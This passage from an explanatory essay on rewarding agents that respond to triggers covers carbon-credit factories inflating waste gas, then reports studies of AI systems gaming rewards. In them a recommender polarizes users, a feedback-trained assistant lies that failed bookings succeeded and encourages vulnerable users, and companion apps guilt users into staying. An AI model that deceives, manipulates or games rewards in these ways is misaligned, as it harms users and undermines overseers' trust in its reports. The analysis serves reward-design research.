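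The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to buyers in richer countries. Some HCFC-22 factories joined it by burning their waste HFC-23, and earned a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the air. In the terms used for the cleaning robot, the waste gas is the trigger, destroying it is the response, and each response earns credits.

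Suppose a factory's HFC-23 waste is 1.5% of its HCFC-22 output by weight. For each tonne of HCFC-22 it makes, it can destroy 15 kilograms of HFC-23 and earn 175.5 credits. If it lets the waste rate rise to 3%, it earns 351 credits. At an illustrative price of €10 per credit, the extra waste brings in €1,755 per tonne of HCFC-22, minus the cost of burning a little more HFC-23 and wasting some raw material.

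The designers of the scheme foresaw part of this problem. They admitted only factories that had already been operating for some years, counted HCFC-22 output only up to past production levels, and gave no credit for waste above 3%. But a factory that could run at 1.5% still gained by raising its waste to the limit. A cap on the number of responses likewise limits how many triggering events are worth causing, but the incentive to cause them remains up to the cap.

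Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects to compare periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they could not. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, and their HCFC-22 output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. Schneider concluded that some of the claimed emission reductions might not be real.

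*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) studied a parallel scheme for industrialised countries. SF6 is another powerful greenhouse gas that some factories produce as waste. All the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6 increased their output of the waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits from producing more of it.

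Other explanations are possible. The share of waste can drift with operating conditions such as temperature and the state of the catalyst. Demand for refrigerant can change how hard a factory runs. Factories may also measure their waste more carefully when credits depend on it. Neither study could assign credits at random, so the factories may have differed in unrecorded ways.

These explanations don't account well for the timing. A worn catalyst could raise the waste rate at one factory, but the wear would not depend on when credits were available. Demand could raise the output of refrigerant without raising the waste rate. In Russia, every project changed in the same direction after its opportunity to earn changed. Both studies compare periods with different rules, which is about as close to an experiment as records of real firms usually come. They are good evidence that the payments increased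 the waste that triggered them, though they can't show what any manager intended.

The intention may not matter for a credit rule. A manager could have changed the operating conditions to make more waste, or stopped trying to keep it low. A comparison with doing nothing would miss the second case, as it missed the robot that ignored a dripping tap.

The harm is also less direct than with a tipped bucket, because the factories burned the extra gas. Suppose a factory would have released its 1.5% of waste into the air without the scheme, and now produces 3% and destroys all of it. For each tonne of HCFC-22, the scheme has prevented emissions worth 175.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But the factory sells 351 credits, which allows the buyers to emit 351 tonnes more. If they do, worldwide emissions rise by 175.5 tonnes, even though the factory itself emits less.

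Schneider proposed a low fixed limit on the waste that a factory could claim to have avoided. In 2011, the scheme's board lowered the limit from 3% to 1%, and the European Union barred the use of these credits in its own carbon market from May 2013. Under the 1% limit, a factory that can't get its waste below 1% earns 117 credits per tonne of HCFC-22 whatever its waste rate, so it gains nothing by producing more waste. But a factory that could reach 0.8% would give up 23.4 credits per tonne by doing so, and each additional tonne of HCFC-22 still brings more credits until the factory reaches its production limit.

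## Which triggers an agent may bring about

The factories did damage by producing more of the gas that earned them credits, but causing a trigger isn't always wrong. It's fine for a caretaker to set off a smoke alarm by pressing its test button, or for a fire warden to order a drill that sends people out of a building that isn't burning.

The four ways of writing a requirement differ most when an agent may cause the trigger itself. Suppose that a robot must respond to alarms and also tests the alarm every week. If the designer requires that an alarm occur and that the robot respond, the test satisfies the requirement. If she scores the state of the building, the test only lowers the score slightly, because of the noise. If she counts only triggers that the robot didn't cause, the test doesn't count. If she makes the robot indifferent to whether alarms occur, it will test only to stay ready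 for a fire. The right treatment depends on what harm the trigger does, which differs between hazards, drills and requests.

A hazard does the same harm no matter who causes it. Coffee ruins the same papers whether a visitor or the robot knocks over the cup, and mopping the desk afterwards doesn't restore them. The designer therefore loses little by forbidding the robot to make messes. If the robot needs practice cleaning up, she can stage a spill in an empty room.

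### Drills and self-tests

A drill prompts the response without most of the harm. Suppose the cleaning robot tests its camera by putting a blue card on the floor, finding it and picking it up. Each test takes 0.05 of effort. The camera has a 1% chance of failing on any day, and the robot doesn't notice the failure until the next test. As before, a mess appears on one day in five and the robot loses 0.8 if it misses one, so it loses an average of 0.16 for each day its camera is broken.

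If the robot tests every n days, testing reduces its reward by 0.05/n per day and undetected failures reduce it by about 0.0008n per day. The total loss is smallest when n is about 8, so a robot that earns reward only for real messes will test its camera roughly once a week. If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each test, the robot gains a net 0.05 every time and will test all day.

Tests would also inflate the robot's response rate, just as puddles of its own making did, so the designer needs a separate label, "test", for the cards. She can then write

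G((mess ∨ test) → F clean),

where ∨ means "or" and picking up a card counts as cleaning, and add a clause that a test must occur every week. This demands that a trigger occur, but the robot can meet the demand without spilling anything. Somebody else should still choose where the card goes, because a robot that picks its own tests can put every card in front of the camera in good light.

### Systems that change the people who ask

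A request is harmless in itself, but an agent can prompt one in ways that range from helpful to coercive. A health care robot can tell its patient that it knows how to find lost glasses, ask whether she would like coffee, or plead with her not to send it away. It can also change what she wants over time.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a program that recommends political articles. It showed each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. Of the five simulated users, the strongly left-wing one began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

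With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half on left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whose preferences it couldn't shift, it recommended what the user already liked. It used the same strategy with four users who were not in the training set.

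Showing the strongly left-wing user eight right-wing articles loses about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If those articles raise the chance of a left-wing click from 40% to the 75% limit, the last 15 articles gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 clicks. However, Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for ten articles and then stayed with the most successful source, and it got about as many clicks as the learning program. Every time they retrained the learning program, it still polarized its users.

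If a click counts as a request to read something, the program changed its users so that they would make more requests. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how strong the effect is in real people. But it shows that a program rewarded for clicks can find and use such an effect without any prior information about it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on ratings from simulated users, starting from about 128,000 prompts in 28 settings. A second model played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

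In one group of settings, the agent must respond to a trigger that comes from a person. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, a hotel or a table, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to avoid the trigger by persuasion, questioning whether the user should travel at all, for example because of the weather.

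Williams, Carroll and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In other settings, users described problems such as gambling or drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

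The users in this study were simulated too, and a booking tool that never works is unrealistic, so the results don't show how common this behavior is in real products. But they matter for anyone who plans to check an agent by sampling its conversations. If 2% of customers receive the bad treatment, a random sample of 50 conversations will include none of them about 36% of the time.

### Assistants that keep the conversation going

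De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a simulated user say goodbye 200 times to each of six real companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their combined replies, for instance by using guilt or hinting at something still to come. The sixth, a wellness app, never did this.

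De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the bot simply wished them well, and 3.60 when it said it wanted to say one more thing. Curiosity explained much of this increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative goodbye, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Because the bot's replies were scripted, the experiment shows that pressure produces messages but doesn't show whether training on message counts teaches a model to apply pressure.

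An agent may also solicit requests because its designers told it to. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers with teasers for further questions. The forum post *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* attributes this to the instructions that OpenAI places before each conversation, not to training. It reports that the models, given no such instructions, produced no teasers in 450 runs of a question that had often drawn one. The shopping assistant in *Quality Over Clicks* (2026) is also openly instructed to solicit requests, by writing three follow-up options for the customer to click. Customers can easily ignore these options, so they are closer to an invitation than to pressure.

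Some developers now judge rewards by whether users return. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared candidate reward signals for Meta's assistant by how well they predicted whether a user would still be active in the second week, and "love" reactions did best. A return visit is a solicited trigger if the agent's conduct brought it about, but it can also mean that the last visit was useful. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live test, with about 6,700 users in each group, in which a new chat policy raised the share of users who came back the next day by 2.15 percentage points. Sessions became 19% shorter, and the total time people spent did not change. That looks more like an assistant that finishes the job sooner than one that tries to keep users engaged, although the return rate alone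 is not enough to tell the two apart.

### A help desk that earns credit for every ticket

Suppose 100 customers write to a company's help desk in a week, each with one software fault, and an agent earns 1 for each ticket it resolves. Repairing a fault takes 0.1 of effort, so an agent that repairs all of them nets 90. These numbers are invented, like those for the cleaning robot.

The agent could also ask each customer, "Is anything else wrong?" Fifteen of them mention a second fault, and six of these would have written about it later anyway. Its logs show that five customers' backups are failing without their knowledge, and it could open tickets for these itself and repair them. It could also open an "account check" for every customer and close it immediately, which takes only 0.02 of effort. Or it could restart the faulty programs instead of repairing them. A restart takes 0.05 of effort,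 and 40 customers come back with the same fault before the week ends.

The table applies the do-nothing comparison to the extra tickets. It also shows whether the customer would approve after seeing the whole record, including the cause of the fault and what the agent earned.

| What the agent does | Tickets | Earnings | Extra tickets credited by the do-nothing comparison | Would an informed customer approve? |
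|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs each reported fault | 100 | 90 | none to credit | Yes |
| Also asks if anything else is wrong | 115 | 103.5 | 6 of 15 | Usually |
| Also repairs five failing backups | 105 | 94.5 | 0 of 5 | Yes, if it may read the logs |
| Also opens an empty ticket for everybody | 200 | 188 | 0 of 100 | No |
| Restarts programs instead of repairing them | 140 | 133 | 40 of 40 | No |

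The do-nothing comparison gives full credit for the restarts, as it did for the puddles under the dripping tap. It also treats the backup repairs and the empty tickets alike. The customer's informed judgment separates all of these cases correctly, but it is much harder to obtain. A customer whose program works again after a restart may give the agent top marks twice because she can't see the cause, just as the simulated travellers couldn't see the booking error. An agent that deals with the same customers for years might also change what they approve of, as the recommender changed what its users clicked.

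Counting a customer's return with the same fault as part of the original ticket doesn't remove the gain from restarts. The agent still earns 100 − 140 × 0.05 = 93 by restarting, compared with 90 by repairing. To make repairing earn more, the designer also has to deduct more than 0.075 for each return. But a deduction gives the agent a reason to keep dissatisfied customers from writing again, for example by telling them that nothing more can be done.

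### What a specification has to settle

Before giving credit for a response, a designer needs to decide whether the trigger is harmful in itself, who may cause it and how often, and how to mark it in the record when somebody has caused it. The table gives plausible answers for three triggers.

| Trigger | Harmful in itself? | Who may cause it? | How often? | Mark in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
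| Spill | Yes | The trainer, in an empty room | As often as training needs | "Staged", hidden from the robot |
| Camera test | Hardly | The robot | Once a week | "Test", left out of the response rate |
| Request to a help desk | No, unless the agent pressed for it | The customer, or the agent by asking | One question per conversation | "Agent asked first" |

These answers also apply to a system that follows the "Cooperate!" goal from synthesis. It may help requests arrive, but only as often and in the ways that the specification allows.

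A record of who made each request doesn't show whether the agent solicited it, so the ticketing system should also store what the agent said beforehand, and the agent should not be able to edit this. For requests, the hardest part is deciding where an invitation becomes pressure. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for chatbots that forbid any tactic that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for, unless an informed adult chooses otherwise. Under a strict reading, even "Is anything else wrong?" breaks this rule, so a help desk would need to state an exception.

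Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on this rule and eight others, using 969 opening messages based on real conversations. The best model, Grok-4.7, broke the rules in 13.8% of the checks. That figure covers all nine rules, including those on flattery and hiding that the speaker is an AI, so it does not measure how often models solicit.

### Permission without credit

A sceptic would call such permissions naive, because an agent will use any permission to cause a trigger as fully as it can if it gets credit for doing so. The factories support this view, since they had a reason to raise their waste to whatever limit the scheme allowed. So do the booking assistants, which turned to persuasion when filtering prevented lying. The sceptic would have the designer forbid all triggers that the agent causes, and accept the loss of some useful ones.

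The objection is strong against giving an agent credit for triggers it causes, but a designer can permit it to cause them without giving credit. The robot tested its camera about once a week to be ready for real messes, and it had no reason to test more often. Requests are more difficult. If the help desk gives no credit for a fault that the agent asked about, the agent loses 0.1 in effort on each request, so it has a reason not to ask, or to ask in a way that invites the answer "no".

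The designer can instead require the agent to ask the question and set the reward for any fault it uncovers slightly above the effort. Suppose an insistent agent could get 40 customers a week to name a second fault instead of 15, and each ticket takes 0.1 of effort. With a reward of 1 per ticket, pressing customers would gain the agent 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 a week. With a reward of 0.15, it would gain only 25 × 0.05 = 1.25, which a small penalty for complaints could outweigh. The designer can also have a person ask the question in a random sample of conversations. If customers name a second fault 15 times in 100 to the person and 40 times in 100 to the agent, the agent is probably pressing them.
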